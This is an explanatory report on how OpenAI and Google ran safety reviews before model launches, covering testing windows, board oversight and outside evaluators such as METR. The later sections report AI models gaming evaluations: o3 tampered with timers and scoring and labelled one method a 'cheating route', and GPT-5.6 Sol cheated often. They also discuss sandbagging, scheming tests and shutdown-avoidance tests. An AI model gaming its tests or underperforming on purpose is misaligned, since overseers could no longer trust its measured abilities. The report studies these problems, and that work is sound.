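Toner has also accused Altman of giving the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, according to the South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*. In one example from press accounts, Altman told the directors at a board meeting in late 2022, before GPT-4's release, that the safety board had approved several contentious features of the model. Toner asked for the documentation and found that the safety board had not approved all of them.

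A false assurance of this kind can do more harm than silence, because a director who has been told that a review is finished is less likely to ask whether it took place, let alone insist on proof. Toner caught the discrepancy only because she insisted on seeing the paperwork.

The second example has better evidence, because the person who received the assurance has testified about it. Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer and briefly replaced Altman during the crisis of November 2023. In a video deposition that the jury watched in May 2026, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she said "No," as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting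 Stuff*.

Murati checked Altman's account with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that Kwon's did not match, according to the trade site AIChief. To be safe, she made sure that the model went through the safety board. She described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related". Her testimony establishes that the two men gave her different accounts, but not why they differed. Altman may have lied, or he may have misunderstood or misremembered what a lawyer had told him.

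Musk's lawyers made a stronger claim about GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 released in November 2023. One of them, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told others it did not need one, according to The Mendocino Voice. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School hired by Musk's side as an expert on nonprofits, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was assuming that Molo's facts were true and had no knowledge of his own about the release.

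AIChief describes the model in Murati's story only as one of OpenAI's GPT models. If it was GPT-4 Turbo, her testimony only partly supports Molo's claim. Altman wrongly said that the model could skip the review, but the review took place because Murati arranged it.

The safety board's approval may not have meant very much in those years. Toner said in her deposition that the board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to The Verge's running coverage, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI*. She compared making AI models to alchemy, since developers had no settled way to test whether one was safe. Her remark is a reason for some caution about all of these disputes, because the review a model missed by bypassing the board in 2022 might not have been very thorough.

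### Bard's reviewers and their report

Google's reviewers knew about Bard, the company's answer to ChatGPT, well before the launch, and many other employees had tried it too. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that staff had called the chatbot "a pathological liar" and begged the company not to release it. According to The Verge, the report drew on interviews with 18 current and former Google workers and on screenshots of internal messages.

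One Google employee said Bard gave scuba diving advice that "would likely result in serious injury or death". Its advice on landing a plane was also dangerous. In February 2023 another employee wrote, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Almost 7,000 people saw the message and many agreed, according to Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard*.

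In the formal review the next month, members of the team led by Jen Gennai, Google's AI governance lead, submitted a risk evaluation concluding that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Gennai overruled it, according to InsideHook's *Google Employees Called AI Chatbot Bard a "Pathological Liar"*, which summarises Bloomberg's account. She had also suggested that some compromises might be necessary to launch sooner. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March.

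The New York Times had reported a more serious version of events about two weeks before Bloomberg. It said Gennai had edited the reviewers' document before it went to more senior people, removing the recommendation against a launch and playing down the dangers. Gennai disputed this, telling the newspaper that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document. Outsiders would have to compare the original and edited documents to tell whether her changes made the assessment more accurate or weakened it.

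Gennai also said the launch was not solely her decision, and that senior leaders from other groups had made it. A company spokesman, Brian Gabriel, told Bloomberg that Google was continuing to invest in the teams that apply its AI Principles. His reply does not address whether the reviewers had recommended waiting. Google did take one real precaution by calling Bard an experiment and at first offering it to a limited number of users. A small release limits the harm if the reviewers are right and lets the company test their concerns.

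The newspapers' accounts have different implications for what the executives above Gennai knew. If she only overruled the evaluation, they could still have read it and disagreed with her. If she removed the recommendation, they may have approved the launch without knowing that the reviewers opposed it. The second possibility resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan found at NASA, where senior officials saw only reassuring summaries. The executives did have some warning, however, because product reviewers had reportedly also raised the dangers of chatbots when Kent Walker, Google's chief lawyer, met research and safety executives.

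### What testers did with GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. When testing times later shrank, people compared them with this gap of roughly six months. OpenAI spent the gap both looking for problems and trying to fix them, so it was longer than any one reviewer's testing window.

Much of what outsiders know about this work comes from the system card, a report on a model's tests and safeguards that OpenAI published with GPT-4. The card describes two main versions of GPT-4. OpenAI had trained the early version to follow instructions but had done less to make it refuse harmful requests. OpenAI had trained the launch version further to be helpful and harmless. Internal staff built automated tests for content such as hate speech, self-harm advice and instructions for crimes, which let them compare successive checkpoints quickly.

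More than 50 outside experts also tested the model. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear risks received early versions to help OpenAI understand the model and "potential deployment risks". Early access gave them an advantage over researchers experimenting with ChatGPT at home, because the public version already had safety training that hid some of what the model could do.

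Lauren Kahn, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, examined how someone might use GPT-4 in a cyberattack on military systems. She told the Financial Times (2023) that she "wasn't expecting it to be quite such a detailed how-to". She and other security testers found that the answers became considerably safer during testing, and OpenAI said that before launch it had trained the model to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests. This is the best evidence that the months of testing were useful, because testers found a problem, developers worked on it, and the testers could then see whether the model had improved.

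Boru Gollo, another outside tester, found that GPT-4 could give biased or very prejudiced answers about particular groups, and that it once "acted like a white person" when talking to him. OpenAI acknowledged that the model could still show biases at launch. Security testers also disagreed about how safe GPT-4 was.

Some outside testers never had access to the version that customers got. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. It found the earlier versions it tested ineffective at these tasks, but it could not train them specifically for the tasks and had no access to the final version. One of the most important safety findings in this comparatively careful review therefore applied, strictly, only to earlier versions. OpenAI noted in the system card that the final version had improvements relevant to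 some of the earlier models' limitations, such as the ability to handle longer texts.

GPT-4 is also an awkward example of patience because Microsoft had tested it in India and then put it into Bing before OpenAI released it. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March, Microsoft confirmed that people trying the new Bing had been using an early version for five weeks (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI's own customers got the model about seven months after training ended, Bing's preview users after about six, and some people in India even sooner. The outside experts' work informed the version OpenAI released in March, but it is much less clear how far it protected the people who had already been talking to Sydney.

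GPT-4 caused less trouble when it launched in OpenAI's own product than it had in Bing a few weeks earlier, in February. This is only weak evidence that the extra work mattered, because Microsoft had built its own chatbot around the model, with its own instructions and search results, and any of these could have contributed to Sydney's behaviour.

### Notice, accuracy and authority

More notice would have helped OpenAI's directors with ChatGPT and the safety board with the test in India. Both groups relied on someone with other priorities remembering to tell them. A company can make notice more reliable by tying it to a step that nobody can skip, such as giving a product team access to the model. But a rule that applied only within one company would not have covered the test in India, because Microsoft had its own copy of GPT-4 and its own reasons to hurry.

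Toner and Murati each heard something inaccurate about a review and had to discover the error themselves. Toner was a director who could demand documents, and Murati was a senior executive who could question the company's top lawyer directly. A junior tester who heard from the chief executive that the lawyers had exempted a model would probably have believed it, or at least not have argued. A rule that only the safety board can exempt a model, and only in writing, would protect reviewers with less authority.

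Bard's reviewers had notice and access, and they reached a clear conclusion, but they had no power to stop the launch, and another month would not have given it to them. Overruling them was not necessarily wrong, because reviewers can be too cautious and someone has to weigh their advice against the benefits of a release. But an executive who overrules a report can still pass it unchanged to the people who make the final decision, so that they know what advice they are rejecting.

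## 2024: GPT-4o and the one-week safety test

OpenAI published its first rules for reviewing severe risks on 18 December 2023, about a month after Altman's dismissal and return. The first big chance to apply them was GPT-4o, a model that works with text, sound and images, which the company launched on 13 May 2024.

### The rules of December 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covers four dangers: cyberattacks, persuasion, a model's ability to act on its own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Staff rate a model low, medium, high or critical for each danger, once without safeguards and once with them. The company may release the model only if every rating with safeguards is medium or below.

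A Preparedness team runs the tests and sends a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leaders and the board. The advisory group assesses the evidence, and its chair sends each case to the leaders with suggested next steps. The leaders decide, with or without the group's advice, and the board may reverse the decision, as under the 2025 version. Directors should receive the documents without having to ask, a clear improvement on 2022, when Toner and her colleagues learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. The advisory group is less independent than the board, since the leaders appoint its members.

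The framework has a fast track for cases where a severe risk develops suddenly and the advisory group has to act at once. It has no equivalent for cases that need more time than planned. Testers must run their evaluations often enough to catch any significant change in ability, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubles. That rule determines when they start, but no rule sets a minimum time between their getting access to a model and the release decision. OpenAI could therefore test a model in a week without breaking any rule about time.

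In one example in the framework, testers find before launch that a newly trained model scores "high" for persuasion. The company holds back the release while staff add safeguards, and customers get the model only after further tests show that the risk has fallen to medium.

### A party before the tests

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that some members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush new tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. The newspaper's account came from three people who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. Before testing began, the company invited employees to a party to celebrate the product. Testers then fitted the severe-risk evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said.

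A representative of the Preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, agreed that the tests took one week and that the timing was "squeezed". But he said a week was enough to complete them. He had seen in April that time would be short and had raised it with company leaders, including Murati. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

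A few weeks before the launch, the team began dry runs so it could start testing as soon as it had the model. It booked human evaluators in different cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She pointed out that OpenAI had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and said it would allow more time in future. The Preparedness representative told the Post that the team was "rethinking our whole way of doing it".

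The two sides agree on most of the facts. The testers had weeks of notice and used them well, but they did not have the final model. When it arrived, they had about a week to test it, and the advisers had even less time to interpret the results. The fallback plan was a sensible precaution because OpenAI could respond to a bad result by changing what customers got, without cancelling the event. But the plan could help only with problems that testers recognised before 13 May.

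The launch party is weaker evidence than it sounds, because companies have to plan launches in advance and the testers expected GPT-4o to pass. Still, a tester who has already received an invitation knows that a failing result would be unwelcome.

### Nine days and a finding after launch

The Wall Street Journal published a second account on 27 September 2024. According to a summary by the technology site Beebom, researchers had nine days for the safety evaluations, worked 20 hours a day, and had no time to double-check the results. Four days later, *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) confirmed parts of this timeline through several of its own sources, including current and former employees, who stayed anonymous for fear of breaching nondisclosure clauses.

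One of these sources said safety teams had pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches at their request, over the objections of commercial teams, but this time she told the safety teams the date could not change. Google was due to open its developer conference on 14 May, and the sources said OpenAI wanted to announce its model first. OpenAI denied this, saying that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates.

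The difference between a week and nine days may not mean much, since the nine days could include preparation and writing up as well as seven days of tests, though neither account gives exact dates. A more important disagreement is about whether the work was finished. The Preparedness representative said the team had completed the tests. The source who spoke to Kahn and colleagues said testing was "not entirely concluded or verified" at launch, and that the team had only a preliminary assessment that the model was safe. Perhaps staff had run all the tests but not checked all the results. If so, they also had too little time to interpret the results, which the usual figures of a week or nine days don't show.

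The newer accounts also include a finding that the Post did not report. After the launch, a safety researcher found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion and told colleagues that the risk might be "high". A "high" rating before launch would have required more safeguards. OpenAI said the higher ratings came from a methodological flaw in the later tests and did not reflect the model's real risk.

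OpenAI published the official rating in its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) in August, almost three months after the launch. The Safety Advisory Group recommended "borderline medium" for persuasion and low for the other three dangers. GPT-4o's articles and chatbot conversations were no more persuasive overall than professional human writing, although they did better in three of 12 comparisons. Under the 2023 framework, a model rated "high" for persuasion must be about as persuasive as someone who can change opinion across a whole country. The published results fall well short of this, so OpenAI's explanation is plausible. But when OpenAI replied to Kahn and colleagues, it did not explain the flaw, so outsiders will find it difficult to judge the researcher's result.

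Even if the later test was wrong, the episode is an argument for allowing more time to interpret test results, because a rushed review can raise false alarms as well as miss real dangers. If the same result had arrived on 12 May, OpenAI's leaders would have had one night to decide whether to ignore it or launch the older version, and probably no chance to find out that the test was faulty.

Persuasion is also slow to measure. For GPT-4o's voice features, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people and questioned participants again a week later to see whether the effect had lasted, so a study like that cannot be done in a week. OpenAI had more time for the voice features because it released them later than the text version. An outside safety researcher told Fortune (2025) that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release, when commenting on OpenAI's April 2025 decision to downgrade it in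 the framework.

GPT-4o's results on some other dangers left more room for error. Given ten attempts at each hacking challenge, it solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. It also failed all 100 trials in which it had to copy itself and keep running without help. Unless poor elicitation hid a great deal of ability, a hurried tester would probably have given the same low ratings. These results are the best support for the representative's view that a week was enough.

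Testing extended beyond that week. OpenAI says it ran severe-risk evaluations throughout the model's development, followed by a final sweep before launch. More than 100 outside red teamers also had access to successive versions from early March to late June, with the last phase devoted to voice. Two independent organisations, METR and Apollo Research, tested whether GPT-4o could carry out long tasks on its own or scheme against its developers. Apollo thought the model was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. But both did this work after the text version was public, so their results could not have influenced the decision to release it.

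OpenAI also told Axios (*OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit*, 2024) that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely, and that this affirmed its confidence in the risk assessment. Safe use is reasonable evidence that the rating was not badly wrong, but much weaker evidence that the review was adequate, because a model with little dangerous ability would have been used safely after almost any review. NASA's managers had drawn similar reassurance from shuttles that came back with damaged seals.

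### How a fixed date shortens the review

A safety review can become shorter without anyone deciding to cut it. Testing the final model comes near the end of a project, after training, fine-tuning and much of the engineering. If one of these steps runs late and the launch date stays the same, less time remains for testing the model and interpreting the results.

In this invented example, executives plan to decide on 31 May whether to release a model. Reviewers hear of the plan on 1 April and expect to get the final checkpoint on 1 May. Then a hardware fault delays training by five days, the product lead asks for six more days of fine-tuning, and engineers need three days to fix the software that testers use to reach the model. The checkpoint arrives 14 days late. The reviewers can keep the original due date for their results or postpone it by a week.

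| | Original plan | Late model, same due date | Late model, later due date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers get access | 1 May | 15 May | 15 May |
| Results due | 22 May | 22 May | 29 May |
| Release decision | 31 May | 31 May | 31 May |
| Testing window | 21 days | 7 days | 14 days |
| Interpretation time | 9 days | 9 days | 2 days |
| Advance notice | 60 days | 60 days | 60 days |

Each delay has a good reason, and the last round of fine-tuning may make the model safer. Together, the delays take 14 of the 30 days between access and the decision, so the reviewers have to choose whether to lose time for testing or for interpreting the results. They still get 60 days' advance notice, so a company that recorded only when it told reviewers about a launch would not see the problem.

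It is also hard for reviewers to object, because by then a delay is expensive and they cannot yet show what another week of testing would find. The Preparedness team's dry runs and advance bookings were good ways to save time, but they could not replace days of testing the actual model.

The simplest remedy is to set the decision date according to when reviewers get access. If executives must wait at least 30 days after reviewers receive the final checkpoint, a model that arrives on 15 May cannot get a decision before 14 June, so a late model delays the launch. A company might reasonably allow less time for a small update, but it should set the minimum before anyone knows how late the model will be.

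OpenAI sometimes moved its launch dates. According to Beebom, Murati postponed the company's search product and GPT-4o's advanced voice mode because they were not ready. If GPT-4o's text launch was meant to pre-empt Google, it was harder to postpone, because launching two weeks later would have defeated that purpose.

The next dispute was over the reasoning model o1. A source told Kahn and colleagues that Altman pushed to release it almost as soon as training ended, largely to impress potential investors in a funding round. Some employees thought o1 was too inconsistent and not safe enough, but executives overruled them and launched a preview on 12 September 2024. The team working to make the model more helpful and safer was still refining it weeks later, although OpenAI normally finishes such work before a launch. In response, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, who sat on the board's safety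 committee, said the release "demonstrated rigorous evaluations" and safeguards at every step. The source did not say how long the o1 tests lasted, so this account is better evidence of pressure to launch than of a short testing window.

### What departing staff complained about

Many safety staff left OpenAI in 2024, and later accounts of GPT-4o often run their complaints together. Only some of them concerned review time.

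William Saunders, a research engineer who resigned in February, came closest. In a podcast interview he described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a product's shipping date. He left three months before the GPT-4o launch, so he was describing earlier work, which suggests that the problem did not start with GPT-4o. His better-known line, that he "didn't want to end up working on the Titanic of AI", was about the company's general direction. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni in just one* quotes it alongside the testing story.

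Jan Leike resigned within days of the launch and wrote on X that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was writing about "the past years", although the timing made this sound like a verdict on GPT-4o. He had led the Superalignment team, which studied how to control future systems more capable than people, while the Preparedness team ran the severe-risk tests. Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (2024) reported another complaint from that spring, that OpenAI had never delivered the computing power it had promised for work on the most dangerous kind of AI. A shortage of computing power can slow safety research, but it is a separate problem from a short launch review.

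*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that in August a former researcher estimated that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) had left. These departures may have made later reviews harder, especially if the people who left knew how the tests worked. It is unclear from the estimate how many of them were launch reviewers.

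In June, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop using confidentiality and non-disparagement terms to block warnings about risk, to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. The letter did not discuss GPT-4o's testing window. OpenAI had faced criticism in May for exit agreements under which former staff could lose their vested shares if they disparaged the company. Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the terms. In July, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that other agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators. OpenAI responded that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

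These agreements limit how far outsiders can rely on the story of the one-week test. Sources who fear losing money or a job will not let a newspaper name them, so readers cannot tell whether they ran the tests or heard about them from a colleague, or whether the Post, the Journal and Fortune spoke to some of the same people. The Post's account is relatively strong because a company representative confirmed the one-week test and the squeezed schedule. The claims about Murati's refusal and the persuasion result depend more on unnamed sources.

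Families who blame ChatGPT for a relative's death have since cited the GPT-4o safety testing in lawsuits against OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued the company that August. They alleged that it had compressed months of planned safety testing into one week to beat Google. Other families made similar claims in lawsuits filed in November 2025. OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death. The plaintiffs still have to prove their claims, and where the complaints repeat press reports, they are not independent evidence.

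The link between the week of testing and these deaths is also less direct than the plaintiffs suggest. The Preparedness tests covered hacking, weapons, persuasion and autonomy, and were not designed to detect whether a chatbot would respond badly to a suicidal teenager over months of conversation. OpenAI also kept changing the model, and later acknowledged that an April 2025 update had made it too eager to please. To connect the short review to a death, a plaintiff would have to show that a longer one would have included the right test, and that OpenAI would have acted on the result.

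## Early 2025: testing time falls from months to days

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had drastically cut the time it allowed for safety tests. Eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, told the newspaper they now had "just days" for evaluations that used to take several months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). Five days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in a long private text before it answers). The people testing o3 were therefore describing a review still under way.

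### What the eight people could see

Some testers of o3 had less than a week to test the model, compared with about six months for GPT-4. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing, TechBriefly reports. Testing had also become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quotes one current tester who called this "reckless".

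The detail about the two months matters most because it suggests that a few days might be too short. But it is one person's recollection, and the news summaries do not identify the capabilities. Testers in 2022 had to invent many of their methods. A team reusing those methods in 2025 might have found the same problems in a week, though it would have had no such head start on dangers that were new in o3.

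Outside testers know which day their access began, which checkpoint they received and when their results were due. They do not see OpenAI's internal tests, and they may not know that another group got longer. The research nonprofit METR had about three weeks with o3, so "just days" was not true of everyone. OpenAI's own staff could see more, but perhaps only their own team's schedule. City AM also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI a year earlier and had no direct view of the o3 tests. He pointed out that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do.

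The sources blamed competition for the rush. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* names Meta, Google and xAI as the rivals OpenAI wanted to keep up with, and TechBriefly adds the Chinese developer DeepSeek. This part of the testers' account is less certain, because they can see a deadline more easily than the reason for it.

### OpenAI's case for faster tests

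OpenAI replied that it had become more efficient and that automated tests had saved time. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's safety systems, said it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also tests models during training, so some of the evidence is available before the final checkpoint. According to The Decoder, the company said the checkpoints it gave to testers were nearly identical to the models it released.

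OpenAI explained its reasoning in the second version of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April, four days after the newspaper's report and a day before o3's release. Reasoning models can gain new abilities with less training than earlier models, so OpenAI expected to release better models more often. A review that required months of expert work for each model would soon fall behind. OpenAI therefore chose to rely on its automated tests between periodic "deeper dives" by experts. Outside organisations test the severe risks only if OpenAI decides the release warrants it and a suitable tester is available.

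OpenAI wants its tests to have high precision and high recall. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of real dangers that set off an alarm. When an automated test replaces experts, a false alarm wastes some time, but a missed danger can go straight into a product. OpenAI can estimate recall only by comparing the automated results with better evidence, such as a laboratory study. If it does this only occasionally, it must assume that a test that worked on the last few models will also work on the next one. That assumption is often reasonable for a modest update, but less so for a model with a new kind of ability.

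The framework also lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

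The argument for the clause is that OpenAI's restraint achieves less once anyone can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But two developers who both reason this way could keep lowering their standards in turn, which the last condition is meant to prevent. The clause covers safeguards and does not permit shorter tests. If anything, it adds work, because someone has to measure what the rival's model can do and how well its safeguards hold.

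The timing bothered the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the release in *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*. He worried that a company that can rewrite its rules just before a launch could remove any rule that would block the launch. He did not think OpenAI had done this, but noted that he could not have known if it had.

### Tests that take hours and tests that take weeks

Many of the results in OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini come from question sets that computers can run and mark quickly. On one set, PersonQA, which asks for facts about people, o3 hallucinated, or made things up, at a rate of 33%, compared with 16% for the earlier o1. OpenAI suggested that o3 makes more claims, both right and wrong, and wrote that it needed more research to understand the cause. It released o3 before it could fully explain the result.

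Automated tests work best when a model scores far below the danger threshold, as GPT-4o did on most of its hacking challenges. o3's biology results were much closer. It scored 43% on questions about laboratory protocols, where experts scored 54%, and 77% on a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, where experts scored 80%. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI warned its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would put them in the High category. The Safety Advisory Group placed o3 below the High threshold. That judgement may well have been correct, but when a model is close to a threshold, a better prompt or an extra tool could change the result. A model that passes a written test may still be unable to guide a beginner through real laboratory work.

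Later in 2025, OpenAI asked a panel of specialists to try their own biological scenarios on GPT-5 and on ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks. The specialists used a model that answers even harmful requests and scored how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes this work as a source of expert judgement that fixed tests may miss.

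Fine-tuning tests take even longer. A tester trains the model further on specialised data, such as biology texts, to estimate how dangerous a determined person could make it. OpenAI had committed to such tests, but the Financial Times reported that it had run them only on older, less capable models. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI responded that no standard requires fine-tuning, that it follows best practice, and that it documents what it does.

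The April framework is consistent with that answer. Under it, testers should match their methods to the access that attackers would have, and OpenAI gives fine-tuning as an example of a method for models whose weights it plans to release. OpenAI kept o3's weights private and tested a version of the model that rarely refused. That test shows what someone might get by evading the safeguards, but not what extra training in biology would add.

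OpenAI went further with gpt-oss, a model whose weights it released in August 2025. Its staff fine-tuned the model to find the worst case in biology and hacking, then spent several weeks sharing results with outside assessors, collecting their recommendations, and changing the procedure in response. Faster computers could have shortened the training, but the assessors would still have needed time to read the evidence, and OpenAI would have needed time to decide what to do with their advice.

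### METR's three weeks with o3

METR's evaluation of o3 is better documented than any testing the newspaper's sources described. METR gives an AI system software tasks to complete by itself and records how long each takes a skilled person. It then calculates the system's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. The horizon was about an hour and a half for o3 and an hour and a quarter for o4-mini. Both models did better than METR had projected from earlier trends.

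OpenAI's system card gives the length of METR's work as 15 days, and METR's report gives it as three weeks. These are probably the same period, since three working weeks have 15 days. OpenAI shared some of its own test results and helped METR interpret the findings. But METR never saw o3's private reasoning, had little other information about the model, and did not know how capable OpenAI had expected it to be. If OpenAI had predicted a much higher score than METR measured, METR would have had reason to suspect that o3 was deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). METR thought this unlikely but acknowledged that its tests could not have detected it.

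METR also did no elicitation. It ran o3 with simple software that let the model run commands and submit an answer. In earlier work on o1, three engineer-weeks of elicitation had more than doubled a similar measurement. If the same work helped o3 as much, its time horizon would be over three hours instead of one and a half. Three engineers might do that work in one week if they were all free, so a short testing window does not always rule it out. However, some improvements depend on the results of the previous attempt.

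Even so, METR found that o3 cheated in 1% to 2% of its attempts. On a task that involved making code run faster, the model tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for instance by changing the timer so that the code appeared to take almost no time. In another attempt, it described its method in a code comment as a "cheating route".

METR found only seven cheating attempts in 164 runs of its AI research tasks, but counting them as successes would have put o3's total score well above that of human experts. On a larger set of general software tasks, eight cheating attempts in more than 1,000 runs would have added only about five minutes to the time horizon. Someone has to know how a test calculates its total, and look at the unusual runs, before deciding whether a few of them matter.

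AI can help with this reading. In a later evaluation, METR used a GPT-5-based monitor to check 385 runs. The monitor flagged 27 as possible cheating, and people confirmed 14. This left people far fewer transcripts to read, but they still had to check the flags because about half were wrong. Counting the 14 runs as failures reduced the model's estimated time horizon by about an hour.

METR did not think o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk, but it concluded that testing a finished model's abilities before release is not enough by itself to manage risk. A longer testing window would not have changed that. To rule out sandbagging, METR needed access to o3's private reasoning or OpenAI's forecasts more than it needed an extra week.

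### When an earlier checkpoint is good enough

METR tested earlier checkpoints of o3, although OpenAI says outside assessors also received the final launch candidates. A former technical employee of OpenAI told the Financial Times that testing a checkpoint and then releasing a different model was bad practice. OpenAI replied that the two are nearly identical. Even if that is true, it may not answer the criticism, because a small change affects some results much more than others.

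An earlier checkpoint can be a good substitute for the final model in tests of dangerous knowledge. If it scores far below a threshold and the remaining training mostly teaches the model to be polite or to refuse harmful requests, the final version is unlikely to have expert knowledge of virology. Testing the earlier version may even reveal more, as it did for the weapons specialists who tested GPT-4 before most of its safety training. The checkpoint is a worse substitute if the last weeks of training add reasoning ability or teach the model to use new tools, because its score is then only a lower limit on what the final version can do.

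Tests of refusals and other safeguards need the final model, because late training often changes this behaviour. In one study for the o3 system card, outside testers gave images to several "near final" checkpoints and compared the answers, and OpenAI grouped the results. The grouped results give a fair picture of the model family but cannot show whether the last version was safer or more dangerous than the one before.

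A company can check how similar two checkpoints are by running the same tests on both, but small tests are bad at detecting differences. The o3 card includes a test with only 30 prompts asking for extremist propaganda, on which o3 gave no unsafe answers and o4-mini gave two. If the prompts are a random sample of such requests, a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%, because a model that fails one time in ten would still pass all 30 about 4% of the time. Two checkpoints could both get perfect scores and still behave quite differently with a million users.

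METR ran into a different problem in November 2025 with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. METR published a dated log of its access, which very few reviewers have done. It received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the second was to be considered final. The next day it was told that a bug might have affected that checkpoint's results and that it should ideally repeat its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

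METR accurately describes this evaluation as taking two weeks, but nearly all the results in its report date from after the warning about the bug, which came two days before the preliminary version was due at OpenAI. The earlier days still let METR set up its software, read the model's reasoning and examine failed attempts. But "two weeks" alone gives a poor idea of how long METR had a working copy of the final model.

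### How outside access changed after o3

METR's later evaluations show that testing time and quality of access can change in different directions. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack author miclchen, collects dates for many of these reviews from system cards and testers' reports. For GPT-5, METR got its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and gave preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. METR could also use an AI system to review the model's reasoning, which helped it conclude that GPT-5 was probably not sandbagging. OpenAI also completed a checklist about how it had trained the model, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls the evaluation "a big step forward".

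| OpenAI model | METR's time | Version METR tested | Access to private reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | Access one week before release | Earlier checkpoint | Not applicable |
| o3 (April 2025) | Three weeks | Earlier checkpoints | No |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Three weeks | Checkpoints from 10 July onwards | Yes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | Two weeks | Early checkpoint, then the final one | Yes, for a sample of runs |
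| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | No figure published | Final checkpoint and a version without guardrails | Yes |

METR went from one week with an early version of GPT-4.5 to much fuller access in 2026. Access did not necessarily improve as much for other testers. The biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to miclchen. Short windows were also common outside OpenAI. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

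The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation also shows that extensive access does not guarantee a reliable measurement. METR (2026) had the final checkpoint, the model's raw reasoning, and reports of incidents inside OpenAI, yet it could not produce a measurement it trusted. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a very large margin of error, if it excluded those attempts.

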